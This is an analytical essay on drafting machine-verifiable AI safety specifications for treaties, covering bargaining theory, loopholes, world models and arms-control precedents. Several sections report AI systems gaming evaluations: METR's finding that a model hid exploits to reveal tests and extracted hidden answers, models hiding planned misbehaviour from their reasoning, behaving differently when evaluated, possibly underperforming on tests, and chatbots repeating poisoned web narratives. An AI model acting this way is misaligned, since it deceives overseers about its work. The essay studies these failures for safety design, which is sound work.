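Suppose a vaguely worded clause will leave one of two states 3 points worse off and the other 5 points better off, and neither can tell which it will be. Each expects to gain 1 on average (half of 5 minus half of 3), so both sign. If the clause is a formula, each government can run it on its own AI systems before signing. The state that would lose then finds out and refuses to sign. Oran Young (1989), in *The Politics of International Regime Formation*, called this helpful kind of ignorance a "veil of uncertainty" and argued that it makes states readier to agree.

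In principle, the winner could pay the loser to sign. A payment of 4 would leave each state 1 better off. But only the loser knows that its loss is 3, so it has an incentive to claim 4.5. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) proved that when a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation, and it's uncertain whether a sale is worthwhile, no procedure can guarantee every worthwhile sale without an outside subsidy. Exact text can put states in a similar position, because each privately knows its own gain or loss, whereas under the vague clause they were equally ignorant.

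States keep agreements partly because they value future cooperation and don't want to lose it. James Fearon (1998) argued in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* that a long future also makes it worth holding out for better terms. Suppose state A would gain 3 more a year from its preferred text than from the alternative, and loses 10 for each year without a deal. If the deal will last two years, getting its preferred text is worth 6, which doesn't justify even one year's delay. If the deal will last twenty years, it is worth 60, and A can rationally hold out for nearly six years if it expects state B to give in, though B may be making the same calculation.

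Machine enforcement would make this worse, because neither state could quietly stop observing a clause it came to dislike, so the terms would matter for as long as the machines enforced them. An expiry date would lower the stakes but make the agreement less reliable. AI also changes quickly, and a specification that took six years to negotiate might describe systems that were no longer in use.

### Combining rival specifications

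If two states propose different specifications, the simplest compromise is to require both. This works well for many physical limits. If one state wants the pressure in a tank kept below 8 bar and the other wants it below 7, keeping it below 7 satisfies both.

It can fail completely for speech. Suppose one state demands that AI systems suppress subversive posts, and the other forbids them to suppress political ones:

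G (subversive → suppressed) ∧ G (political → ¬suppressed)

The arrow means "if … then", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". When someone writes a post that is both subversive and political, the system has no permitted action. Software can find such contradictions before anyone signs, which is an advantage over prose, but the states still have to decide what to do about them. They could instead accept systems that meet either specification, but then each state would go on doing what it wanted to do anyway.

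Another method is to rank the rules. Censi, Slutsky, Wongpiromsarn and colleagues (2019) developed it for self-driving cars in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*. Each rule gives every possible course of driving a score for how badly that course violates the rule, with 0 for no violation. One course is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it scores worse, it scores better on some higher-ranked rule. A car may therefore cross a solid line to avoid a pedestrian if protecting people ranks above staying in lane.

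If the rules are ranked, the system still has a permitted action when they conflict, but the states now compete over the ranking. If "suppress subversive posts" ranks above "never suppress political posts", the state that wanted the second rule loses every case where the two conflict, and those are the only cases it was worried about.

Censi and colleagues do not require a complete ranking, however, so negotiators could leave the two speech rules unranked. Neither suppressing the post nor leaving it up would then count as better, and each state could build its systems to do what it prefers. The formula would still have only one reading, but it would permit either action. This is about as close as logic comes to constructive ambiguity, and it weakens the argument that exact text removes a means of agreement. It helps only where each state can tolerate either behaviour from the other's machines,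 so a state that fears the other's systems won't agree to leave the rules unranked.

A third method is to choose the text by formula. The best-known of the bargaining solutions that interest ARIA comes from John Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). Each state's gain from a text is what the text is worth to it minus what it would get with no deal. The solution is the text for which the product of the two states' gains is largest. Nash also allowed the parties to choose by lottery, which treaty negotiators are unlikely to do. Suppose no deal is worth 2 to state A and 1 to state B, and they have three texts to choose from.

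| Text | Worth to A and B | Product of gains | Product if A claims that no deal is worth 4.5 to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8 and 2 | 6 × 1 = 6 | 3.5 × 1 = 3.5 |
| Second | 5 and 5 | 3 × 4 = 12 | 0.5 × 4 = 2 |
| Third | 3 and 6 | 1 × 5 = 5 | Ruled out: worse for A than no deal |

The second text wins if both states are honest. If A claims that walking away without a deal is worth 4.5 to it, the first text wins, and A gets 8 instead of 5 while B gets 2 instead of 5. Any claim between 4 and 8 has the same effect.

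B can bluff too. If it claims that no deal is worth 3 to it, the first text drops out and the second wins again. But if B claims 5.5, all three texts drop out, even though both states would be better off with any of them than with no deal.

The formula's result is only as reliable as these claims, which a verifier can't check. The value a government places on having no deal may depend on how confident it is of winning an AI race, and it is unlikely to reveal that to its rival. States that distrust each other would mostly argue about the inputs, though Nash's method may still help a mediator who has good independent estimates of them.

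### Leaving the decision to a standard

States could avoid much of this by agreeing on a standard, such as a ban on "unreasonable risk", and letting someone apply it later. Louis Kaplow (1992), in *Rules versus Standards*, argued that a rule takes more work to write, because lawmakers have to decide its content in advance, while a standard takes more work each time someone has to predict or apply it. Rules save work overall when the same situation comes up often, because lawmakers decide the content only once. If situations are rare and varied, most of the work of writing a rule is wasted.

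AI systems make enormous numbers of decisions, which favours rules, but in circumstances too varied to list in advance, which favours standards. Writing a rule takes more effort between states because they must also bargain over it, as described above, so standards should appeal more to treaty negotiators than to a parliament. The drawback of standards is that a tribunal usually decides what they require only after the harm has occurred.

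*Treaty-Following AI*, an article published by the Institute for Law & AI, proposes that the AI system apply the standard itself before it acts. The system would follow its government's instructions unless doing so would breach a designated treaty, which would be written in more or less ordinary language. This approach is Level 2 on the scale of Dalrymple and colleagues.

In the simplest version, the system writes out its legal reasoning before accepting a goal or taking a step. It looks for treaty provisions that the plan might breach and works through the plausible readings. If the text is unclear, it may consult other international law or the rulings of an arbitral body attached to the treaty. It then estimates the likelihood of a breach and refuses if it exceeds an agreed level of legal risk. This would greatly reduce the cost that Kaplow associates with applying a standard, and it would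 let diplomats keep their usual vocabulary.

Current systems already do some of this fairly well. In an experiment the article cites, AI-written submissions entered anonymously in a leading moot court competition in 2025 earned average to superior scores, though the judges found their substantive analysis weaker than their organisation. The article describes today's agents as too brittle for direct use, and its proposal is meant for more capable ones.

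One weakness is that a model's written reasoning may not be the reasoning it used. In tests by the legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis, language models correctly described how to identify a rule of customary international law and gave plausible answers. Further questioning revealed that, instead of using that method, they had drawn on a general search of the literature, including reports by non-profit groups. Training can make this worse. When developers penalised models for openly planning misbehaviour in their reasoning, the models learned to leave the plans out.

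*Treaty-Following AI* suggests that the parties could stress-test the systems until the parties accept their conclusions, whatever the reasoning behind them. That would be reasonable if the systems behaved the same way outside tests, but the article also cites evidence that some models change their behaviour when they recognise an evaluation.

States could also tamper with the evidence the systems consult. The Vienna Convention directs interpreters to consider how the parties have applied a treaty in practice, and much of that record is online. A pro-Russian group of websites known as the Pravda network has published as many as 10,000 articles a day, probably to influence language models, and in later tests leading chatbots repeated its false narratives at least 33% of the time. Somebody could spread false accounts of state practice in the same way. The article proposes letting the systems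 consult only authenticated records, which seems workable for a new treaty with few parties.

The most serious problem here is partiality. A vague clause often has several defensible readings, and government lawyers tend to choose the one that suits their government. According to the article, states are unlikely to deploy agents that ignore their interests altogether in such cases. Constructive ambiguity would then return in a new form, with each state's agents acting on that state's reading tens or hundreds of thousands of times a year. Two foreign ministries can live with different readings for decades because they seldom have to act on them. I expect states would find such differences harder to tolerate when their agents act on them so often.

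### The talks on autonomous weapons

For more than a decade, governments have met under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons to discuss weapons that choose and attack targets without a human operator. The main obstacle, according to an Associated Press report carried by WFTV, is that the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

The parties had to define lethal autonomous weapons systems before they could regulate them, and that task fell to a Group of Governmental Experts (the GGE on LAWS). In 2025 its chair proposed to cover weapons that can "select and engage" a target without human intervention. Whether to add "identify" was one of the most debated issues in a week of talks that September, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, a newsletter by disarmament campaigners. The addition mattered because each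 extra condition in a definition can only shrink the set of weapons it covers.

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the negotiating draft of 18 December, restored "identify". To reassure states that feared a narrower scope, it added that a weapon still counts if a human operator sets the parameters of the target. Another paragraph allowed for later changes to the description and for excluding certain types of system. The opening words were in square brackets, which usually means that states have not agreed on them.

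At the group's last session, which ended in early September 2026, the dispute moved to word order, according to *10년 끌다 30시간 벼락치기... AI 살상무기 문턱 낮아졌다*, an OhmyNews article by a participant from a South Korean peace group. The draft referred to a "specific group of targets", while Pakistan, Brazil, Austria, Norway, Bangladesh and the Red Cross wanted a "group of specific targets". Pakistan feared that a profile, such as people in uniform carrying weapons, could pass as a specific group, and that a weapon that selected its own targets from that group would then fall outside the description.

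The original wording stayed, but the chair read an interpretation into the record. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the phrase means a grouping that the personnel behind the attack have determined, such as a particular formation. A weapon that itself selects which members of a category to attack remains covered. This largely answers Pakistan's worry, but the chair's spoken statement is not part of the text, so a verifier would not check against it. In a formal specification, the states would have had to put the chair's explanation into the definition and agree on every term in it.

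States also argued over whether humans should exercise "human judgment and control" or "control and human judgment". Egypt objected that with control first, a state might claim to comply just by fitting a safety device. China, Ireland, Norway, Pakistan and Brazil also wanted judgment first, OhmyNews reported, while the United States, Britain, Israel, Japan and South Korea preferred control first, and got it. In logic, "A and B" is the same as "B and A", so a formal text would have prevented the dispute over word order, but not the underlying disagreement. Ireland and Norway eventually secured an extra sentence requiring humans to judge what measures the law demands, however they exercise control, which would be very hard to formalise.

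The group adopted its report by consensus, but dropped some content to do so. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists references that were removed after Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes, including references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. A formal specification would most naturally try to capture these properties. Turkey joined the consensus only after stating for the record that it read the text as creating no new obligations, and that even "must" referred only to duties each state already had.

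A conference of the parties met in November to decide what to do with the report. By then 76 states supported negotiating binding rules, including 70 parties to the convention, a majority of its members. Magnus Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, followed the drafts through the final night. He works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, so his account is not neutral, but it is unusually detailed. A proposed "framework protocol" became a "protocol", then an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", and then one with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, the text still called for the parties to "negotiate" an instrument including "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three on 21 November, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and "prohibitions and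 restrictions" had been removed.

The parties now have two years to elaborate an instrument by consensus, and its legal status remains open. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" that kept a binding treaty possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). In Løvold's view, the same words give Russia and the United States a veto over any binding rules. The text presumably passed because it allows both readings.

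Better definitions of the weapons would not have changed the outcome, because Russia's delegation reportedly said that it had no instructions to agree to negotiations of any kind. The earlier dispute over the description is more relevant to formal text. The experts reached consensus on one paragraph with the help of an oral explanation and a promise that the wording could change, neither of which a formal specification allows.

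States that want exact rules could leave the consensus forum and write them with other willing states. Some did this for anti-personnel mines in 1997, after talks under the same convention had produced only partial restrictions. The resulting treaty bans the mines outright and defines them in a sentence, but the United States, Russia and China have never joined. A safety specification negotiated that way could be much more precise, but it might not bind the states with the most advanced AI.

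## Under-specification and loopholes

A state exploits a loophole when it obeys every word of a text, however exact, and still does what the other parties meant to prevent. Loopholes arise from under-specification, which is the text's failure to settle a case that its drafters would have wanted settled. All treaties have gaps, but gaps matter more in a safety specification because AI systems are good at finding them and a verifier has no discretion to object.

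### One clause and its gaps

Suppose the parties agree that no covered system may take an action with more than a 1% chance of killing 1,000 people within 30 days. In symbols, every action a of a covered system must satisfy

P(D(a) ≥ 1000) ≤ 0.01

where D(a) is the number of people that a kills within 30 days. The clause looks fairly strict, but it has at least four kinds of gap.

| Kind of gap | How it arises | What the clause permits |
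|---|---|---|
| Omitted value | The text leaves out something the parties care about | Blinding 100,000 people |
| Proxy | The text measures one thing as a stand-in for another, and the two come apart | Releasing a poison that kills on day 31 |
| Scope | The text applies only to certain systems or acts | Passing the plan to a system that is not covered |
| Threshold | The text permits anything just inside a limit | Killing 999 people for certain |

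A threshold also fails when small risks accumulate. A system could take ten actions that each have a 0.9% chance of killing 1,000 people. If the actions are independent, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.991¹⁰, or about 8.6%. For a hundred such actions, it is about 60%.

The obvious fix is an annual risk budget, which requires the chances of harm from all of a system's actions in a year to add up to no more than 1%. A system that takes a million actions a year could then average a risk of no more than one in a hundred million per action. No world model of a human society is likely to be that accurate, so the verifier would have to refuse many harmless actions. A developer could also split the work among a hundred systems, each with its own 1% budget. To prevent that, the parties would have to set one budget for each state as a whole and bargain over the shares.

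Extending the window from 30 days to ten years would catch the slow poison, but the world model would then have to forecast ten years of consequences. Most large decisions affect who dies over ten years, if only through traffic and pollution, so the parties would depend even more on a default to separate the deaths an action causes from those that would have happened anyway.

A clause that caps the chance of 1,000 or more deaths at 1% doesn't restrict actions that kill 999 people, and lowering the threshold to 100 would still permit actions that kill 99. It would be better to limit the expected number of deaths, say to 10, which is 1% of 1,000. This would also close a much worse gap, because the original clause treats human extinction the same as 1,000 deaths and so permits a 0.9% chance of it, or more than 70 million expected deaths. But the new limit would also restrict ordinary public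 decisions. Choosing the strains for next winter's flu vaccine can cause or prevent far more than ten deaths, so the parties would have to let lives saved offset lives lost, and agree on a rate.

To stop a system from handing its plan to another, the clause could count every death that the system's output helps to cause. But if the system answers chemistry questions for thousands of strangers, the world model would have to predict what they all do with the answers. The parties could instead ban covered systems from sending anything to uncovered ones, but this would cut the covered systems off from most of the world's software.

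Adding blindness to a clause about deaths requires states to agree on how many cases of blindness count as one death, and the clause might also omit other harms, such as a wrecked power grid. A well-drafted treaty would still include several such additions, but each one adds a number to negotiate or enlarges the world model, which makes the specification harder to agree on and verify.

### What optimisation does to an incomplete text

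*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models how much damage an omitted value can do. In the model, a person cares about L attributes of the world, but the goal she gives a robot mentions only J of them, with J < L. More of any attribute is always better, but limited resources force trade-offs between them.

One published example is a system that recommends online content. Its designer cares equally about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Each has a numerical level, and the squares of the four levels can sum to at most 100. The highest possible total is 20, with each at 5. If the system maximises only revenue and engagement, and no level can fall below 0, those two rise to about 7.1 each and the other two fall to 0. The total drops to about 14.1, even though both of the measured levels have risen.

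Their first theorem is that if the system settles on a final state, every unmentioned attribute is at its minimum, because otherwise the system could have traded away a little more of it. The second is that optimising the incomplete goal pushes the person's welfare to any given level or below, however low that level is, if two conditions hold. Moving the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or bad, and at least one unmentioned attribute must be able to fall far enough for welfare to reach that level.

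A treaty clause differs from the goal in this model because a system only has to satisfy the clause. But the system's owner will also give it a goal, such as profit or military advantage. The first theorem's reasoning then applies to anything that neither the goal nor the clause mentions. If sacrificing a little of it yields more of the goal, the system will sacrifice it.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two fixes. The robot could leave every attribute the goal doesn't mention unchanged, though Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell accept that this is hard when there are many such attributes and nobody knows them all. The person could instead keep updating the goal so that it always contains the attributes that currently matter most. This guarantees improvement only if the robot wastes nothing and does not change the world too quickly for the person to react. Treaty parties can take years to react,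 so the second fix suits them badly unless they find a much faster way to amend the text.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy hackable if it and the true measure rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. In the paper's example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each equally. If she asks it to clean only the attic and bedroom, the proxy is not hackable, because no choice that scores better on it is truly worse. If she asks only for the attic, the proxy ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, even though she values two clean rooms more than one.

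When a system can choose from all possible policies, including random ones, every proxy is provably hackable unless it ranks the policies exactly as the true measure does or is indifferent between them. A lottery between policies illustrates why. Suppose both measures agree on the best and the worst policy. A third policy is truly as good as a 70% chance of the best one and a 30% chance of the worst, but the proxy values it like a 50% chance of each. A lottery with a 60% chance of the best policy and a 40% chance of the worst then scores higher than the third policy on the proxy but is truly worse.

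With a finite list of policies, a useful unhackable proxy always exists, though negotiators might not pick it. This result gives some support to narrow treaties, because a DNA synthesiser that can only make sequences from an approved list is much closer to the finite case than a general-purpose agent is.

The definition is strict, as Skalse and colleagues admit, and a hackable proxy may not lead to any hacking in practice. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a looser test, which counts a system as hacking only if optimising it makes it do worse on the true measure than some base policy. In the paper's traffic simulation, the base policy is typical human driving. States that adopted this test would also have to negotiate which base policy to use.

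A small error in a proxy can do great damage. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), a system receives a large reward for reaching its goal and then has to wait a long time before it can try again. With a reward of 100 and a wait of 1,000 steps, for instance, the goal yields about 0.1 per step on average. If the proxy mistakenly gives a reward of 5 per step for standing at a point on the way, the system stays there forever.

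Skalse and colleagues recommend restricting the available policies or the amount of optimisation. A safety specification restricts the available policies, so their result partly supports having one. But the specification becomes a problem if a developer trains its systems to obtain certificates, because the systems then optimise it as a proxy.

### Models that already exploit gaps

In June, METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, reported that it had detected cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at a higher rate than for any other public model it had tested with the same setup. METR was estimating the model's time horizon, which is how long a software task takes humans when the model has a 50% chance of completing it. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests used to mark it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that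 detailed the expected answer.

METR's time horizon estimate depends heavily on how it counts attempts that involved cheating. The estimate is about 11.3 hours if they count as failures, which is METR's usual practice, 71 hours if they are excluded, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. METR does not consider any of these figures robust. Someone has to decide which successes are real, and a verifier that accepts whatever satisfies the text cannot make that decision.

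The evidence has limits. METR notes that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had the right to review the report, though METR says this didn't change its conclusions, and the finding is unfavorable to OpenAI. More importantly, the tests had bugs, and a short proof checker offers far fewer places to cheat. But the specification and the world model are much larger than the checker, and a system trained to get certificates would look for gaps there.

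### Carriers under 10,000 tons

States exploited exact definitions long before AI. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the total tonnage of aircraft carriers that each of five naval powers could own, and Japan's limit was 81,000 tons. The treaty counted only ships above 10,000 tons as carriers. Japan designed the Ryujo to fall below that threshold so that she would not count toward the 81,000 tons, as Rickard (2019) notes in *Carrier Ryujo from the left*.

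The London Naval Treaty of 1930 closed the loophole before Japan had finished the ship. The new definition, which NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* reproduces, covers any carrier "whatever its displacement". The repair was easy because the parties only had to delete the displacement threshold, and the loophole had produced only one ship in eight years.

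The new definition still did not cover every ship that could carry aircraft. It applied to ships designed for the "specific and exclusive purpose" of carrying aircraft, and a separate paragraph exempted cruisers and destroyers that merely had a flight deck. In the mid-1930s Japan began building submarine tenders that it could quickly convert into carriers. While the treaty was in force, these ships counted as tenders, whatever the Japanese navy planned to do with them. Japan converted them around 1940, after the treaty had expired.

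Other states had time to notice the Ryujo and write a new clause because building a warship takes years and rival navies can watch the shipyard. They would have much less time if an AI system found a gap in a specification and exploited it the same afternoon.

### Speeds and ranges for missile defence

Negotiators have also tried to repair a vague clause by adding numbers. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 restricted American and Soviet defences against strategic missiles, roughly those that could reach the other side's homeland, but not against shorter-range ones. To protect this distinction, Article VI barred both countries from giving other defences the "capabilities to counter strategic ballistic missiles" or testing them "in an ABM mode". The treaty defined neither "strategic ballistic missile" nor "ABM mode", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic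 Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements* (2000).

By the 1990s the United States wanted defences against missiles such as the Chinese CSS-2, with a range of 3,500 km and a peak speed of about 5 km per second. But an earlier agreement had counted a Soviet submarine missile with a range of only 1,400 km as strategic. By that standard, missiles like the CSS-2 were also strategic, so defences against them could have breached the treaty.

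The United States proposed that a defence should count as anti-ballistic only if it had demonstrated that it could destroy a target moving faster than 5 km per second. Russia wanted a limit of 3 km per second for targets and the same limit for interceptors. The interceptor limit would have allowed the American army's most advanced new interceptor, which reportedly flew at about 2.8 km per second, but ruled out two navy options at 4 to 4.8 km per second. Both governments knew which systems each limit would cover, and they argued over the limits for about four years.

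They split the problem in two. Under the Standing Consultative Commission's *First Agreed Statement* (1997), a defence automatically complies with Article VI if its tests stay within three limits:

- The interceptor never exceeds 3 km per second.
- The target never exceeds 5 km per second.
- The target's range is no more than 3,500 km.

An attachment specifies that the speeds are relative to the Earth. For faster interceptors, the Standing Consultative Commission's *Second Agreed Statement* (1997) keeps both limits on targets, but each state still had to judge for itself whether a system that met them complied with the treaty. The same statement bans space-based interceptors "to preclude the possibility of ambiguous situations". This avoids having to define a boundary, but it also forbids some systems that might have been harmless.

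Russia had objected that a defence could be capable of stopping strategic missiles without ever demonstrating it. Test performance is therefore an imperfect proxy for capability. The final text relied on tests anyway, presumably because the parties could observe them. An AI treaty that used evaluation scores would have the same weakness, and an AI system, unlike an interceptor, might deliberately underperform in a test.

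The numbers never took effect, so nobody knows how well they would have worked. Russia approved the package in 2000, but the United States never ratified it, and efforts to bring it into force ended after the United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty in June 2002, according to the Arms Control Association. The negotiations do show that states can agree on an exact safe zone while leaving the contested cases to a standard, although a verifier could check only the safe zone.

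### Good faith and purpose

Lawyers and economists have long studied contracts that don't cover every case. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that misspecified goals for AI systems are the same problem, and that such misspecification is routine and largely unavoidable. People can't foresee every circumstance, and some of what they care about can't be described clearly or checked with reasonable effort.

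Contracts between people work despite this, because courts and social norms supply terms that nobody wrote down. Suppose a company pays a worker for each box she carries across a room, and one day a vase stands in her way. She walks around it, although the contract does not mention vases, because she knows she would have to pay for the damage or lose her job. A robot that earns a reward only for moving boxes knocks the vase over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution for AI will need a way to draw on such outside norms.

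A treaty tribunal can supply unwritten terms too, since Article 31 requires it to consider good faith and purpose. The best example is perhaps a dispute over the whaling convention, which allows states to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research". Japan used this exception to take hundreds of whales a year in the Antarctic despite a ban on commercial whaling. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's programme did not qualify. The judges did not have to establish Japan's intent, because they asked whether the programme's design, including the number of whales, was reasonable given its stated research aims.

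A verifier would have checked that Japan had issued a permit labelled "research". But the tribunal was slow, as the whaling programme had been running since 2005. Japan later left the convention and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters. International courts generally depend on the consent of the states before them, and many arms control treaties give courts no role. Appeals to purpose work well against harms that build up over years, but poorly against a harm that an AI system can complete in a day.

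### The general purpose criterion

The Chemical Weapons Convention combines exact lists with a broad definition that covers what the lists miss. Its three schedules name particular chemicals and chemical families that states must declare and open to inspection. But the schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons", according to the version published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW, 2019), which runs the inspections.

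Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the OPCW publishes, defines all toxic chemicals and their precursors as chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The exception applies only as long as their types and quantities fit those purposes. Under this rule, called the general purpose criterion, chlorine is legal for treating water but is a chemical weapon when dropped on a town. The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?*, written after the 2018 attack on Douma in Syria, explains that the criterion, unlike a list, also covers chemicals that nobody has invented yet. The nerve agent that poisoned a former Russian spy in Salisbury in 2018 was on none of the Convention's schedules of chemicals, but the criterion still made it a chemical weapon.

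Part of the criterion translates well into a backstop for a formal specification. If a water company needs 50 tonnes of chlorine a year, a formula can forbid its purchasing system from ordering 500. An AI system's declared task could similarly determine which tools, data and computing power it may use, and a verifier could check those limits without knowing anyone's intentions.

The specification could also copy the structure of Article II, which prohibits a whole class and then lists exceptions. It would forbid every action not part of a declared task. This would close many gaps, including most of those that negotiators failed to imagine. But it would also forbid useful actions that nobody thought to declare, such as warning the town about a gas leak next door, and give states an incentive to declare their tasks as broadly as possible.

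The word "intended" is much harder to formalise. Intent isn't a physical quantity in the world model, and the same order for chlorine can have an innocent purpose or a murderous one. The parties could use a learned predicate, such as a neural network that classifies purposes. But Skalse and colleagues consider learned measures of reward almost certainly hackable and recommend against optimising them without further checks. The network would probably be hackable too if a system searched for plans that the network misclassified.

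A backstop is more promising outside the specification. The treaty's articles could keep a general duty in prose and make a certificate necessary but not sufficient for compliance. A state could then hold a valid certificate and still be in breach, just as a state can possess a chemical weapon under the Chemical Weapons Convention even if the chemical is not on the convention's schedules. If the treaty also gave some body the power to suspend a system quickly, the backstop could be used to prevent harm as well as to assign blame.

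This would make the certificate less appealing. A government that distrusts its rivals may fear that they will use the general duty to shut down systems that met every exact requirement. Parties to the chemical treaty accepted a similar risk, but they were mostly giving up weapons, whereas parties to an AI treaty would be risking systems on which their economies might depend. Some states would refuse. Even so, a specification without a general duty seems worse, since its drafters would have to foresee everything.

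### Gaps that negotiators leave on purpose

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield list several reasons why people deliberately leave gaps in contracts they could have made more complete. The drafters may expect to know more later and plan to renegotiate, or trust a third party to fill the gap when a dispute arises. The Second Agreed Statement seems to contain a gap of the first kind, because it left faster interceptors to national judgement and committed the parties to further consultations as the technology developed.

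In ordinary prose, a deliberate gap leaves each side free to argue its own case, but in a formal specification it favours one side. If the specification lists prohibitions, anything it omits is permitted, which favours the state that wants to act. If it lists permissions, anything it omits is prohibited, which favours the state that wants to stop others. Negotiators who agree to leave a question open would therefore still have to decide whose position applies in the meantime.

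Some gaps survive because one party hides them. In the contract literature, a party that knows of a missing case may not mention it, because doing so would reveal valuable private information. A government whose engineers notice that their own system escapes the draft's restrictions has the same reason to keep quiet. With modern AI, every delegation could search a draft for loopholes before signing. The state with the best models would find the most, and it could insist on closing those that hurt it without disclosing the others.

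A joint search for loopholes would help a little. The parties could run the same tools on the same draft and publish every gap they found, much as software companies invite outsiders to attack a product before release. This would remove the easy loopholes and make it harder for a state to claim later that it had exploited one by accident. But it would not reveal loopholes that a government had found with its own models, and no clause could force the government to disclose them.

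## Agreeing on the model of the world behind the proof

Even a specification without loopholes protects people only to the extent that the world model behind it is accurate. Suppose two states sign the same limit on deaths, but one state's model assumes that every hospital has a backup generator and the other's does not. An AI system's plan for power cuts could meet the limit under the first model and exceed it under the second, so the states have in effect signed different treaties. They therefore have to agree on the model too, whether or not they put it in an annex.

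### How errors in the model add up

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple bound on how far a wrong model weakens a proof. Suppose a system provably satisfies its specification for n steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. In the real world, the system then satisfies the specification with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If a system runs a power grid in one-hour steps, and its model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong at each step, the bound for the 8,760 steps in a year is 0.9999⁸⁷⁶⁰, or about 42%. The system may do much better, because many model errors are harmless, but the proof doesn't guarantee it. For the bound to reach 99.999%, the chance of an error each hour would have to be about 1 in 900 million. Verifying one day at a time gives a bound of 99.8% per day, but over 365 days that compounds to the same 42% unless someone corrects the model along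 the way.

A verifier can't prove the value of ε, because ε measures how the model differs from the world. Somebody has to estimate it, and a state that needs a certificate for its own system will want a low estimate.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of building the model on a scale from 0 (no model) to 5. Level 1 is a trained simulator that nobody can inspect. At Level 2, a machine learns models of cause and effect, and people test whether it assigns enough probability to models from the scientific literature. At Level 3, human experts have fully audited the models. Level 4 requires a proof that the model is a sound simplification of the laws of physics, and Level 5 requires the specification to hold in every possible world. Very few useful specifications meet Level 5, though negotiators would not need to agree on a model for one that did. Level 3 is the natural choice for a treaty, because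 each state's experts could go through the model line by line.

### When the states' models disagree

Suppose the treaty limits the chance of a fatal grid failure to 1 in 100,000 a year. State A wants to run a system whose risk is 1 in a million according to A's model and 1 in 1,000 according to state B's. The definition of guaranteed safe AI allows either a set of world models or a probability distribution over them, and each option gives the negotiators a possible rule.

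With a set, the system has to meet the limit in every party's model. The states then don't have to settle who is right, but the most pessimistic state decides every case. With a distribution, each model gets a weight and the verifier averages the risks. If B's model has weight w, the system passes if

w × 0.001 + (1 − w) × 0.000001 ≤ 0.00001

This requires w to be below about 0.9%. With equal weights, the average risk is about 50 times the limit. Even with averaging, B gets the outcome it wants unless the parties give its model almost no weight.

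They could average the exponents instead. With equal weights, risks of 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻³ average to 10⁻⁴·⁵, or about 3 in 100,000. The system still fails, but it would pass if B's weight were a third or less. Forecasters use both kinds of average, so the states would have to negotiate the formula as well as the weights.

Both formulas give states a reason to slant their models. With the ordinary average and equal weights, B can block the system by submitting any risk above 2 in 100,000, however low A's figure is. With the average of exponents, A can cancel out B's figure of 1 in 1,000 by claiming a risk of 1 in 10 million. If there are at least three models, the parties could use the median, which no single state can push beyond the range of the others' figures. They could also apply the same model to everyone's systems, so that a state exaggerating the dangers of AI-run grids would block its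 own. But a state could still slant details that affect only its rivals, such as the failure rate of a chip it doesn't use.

Experience could gradually correct the weights. Suppose both models start at 50% and the parties update by Bayes' theorem, which multiplies each model's weight by the probability it gave to what happened, then rescales the weights to total 100%. Each year that a copy of the system runs without a fatal failure slightly lowers the weight of B's model, which falls below 0.9% after about 4,700 such years. A single fatal failure would multiply the odds in favour of B's model by 1,000. In principle, 4,700 copies could supply the failure-free years in one calendar year, but copies of the same software tend to fail for the same reasons, so their records are not independent. The copies would also have to run somewhere before they were certified.

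### Deals that reward the better forecaster

Shifting weight between models seems reasonable, but an efficient deal would also shift weight between the states' interests. Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) proved this in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* for two parties that share a machine but have different goals and different beliefs about the world. They call a deal Pareto optimal if no other deal would make one party better off without making the other worse off, when each judges by its own beliefs.

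If the parties have the same beliefs, the machine can achieve this by maximising a weighted sum of their utilities with fixed weights, as the economist John Harsanyi had shown. If their beliefs differ, the weight on party j's utility generally has to change over time, in proportion to

wⱼ × Pⱼ(observations so far | actions so far)

Here wⱼ is the weight that party j bargained for at the start, and Pⱼ is the probability that its model assigned to what the machine has since observed. A party whose model predicts those observations better gets more of what it wants.

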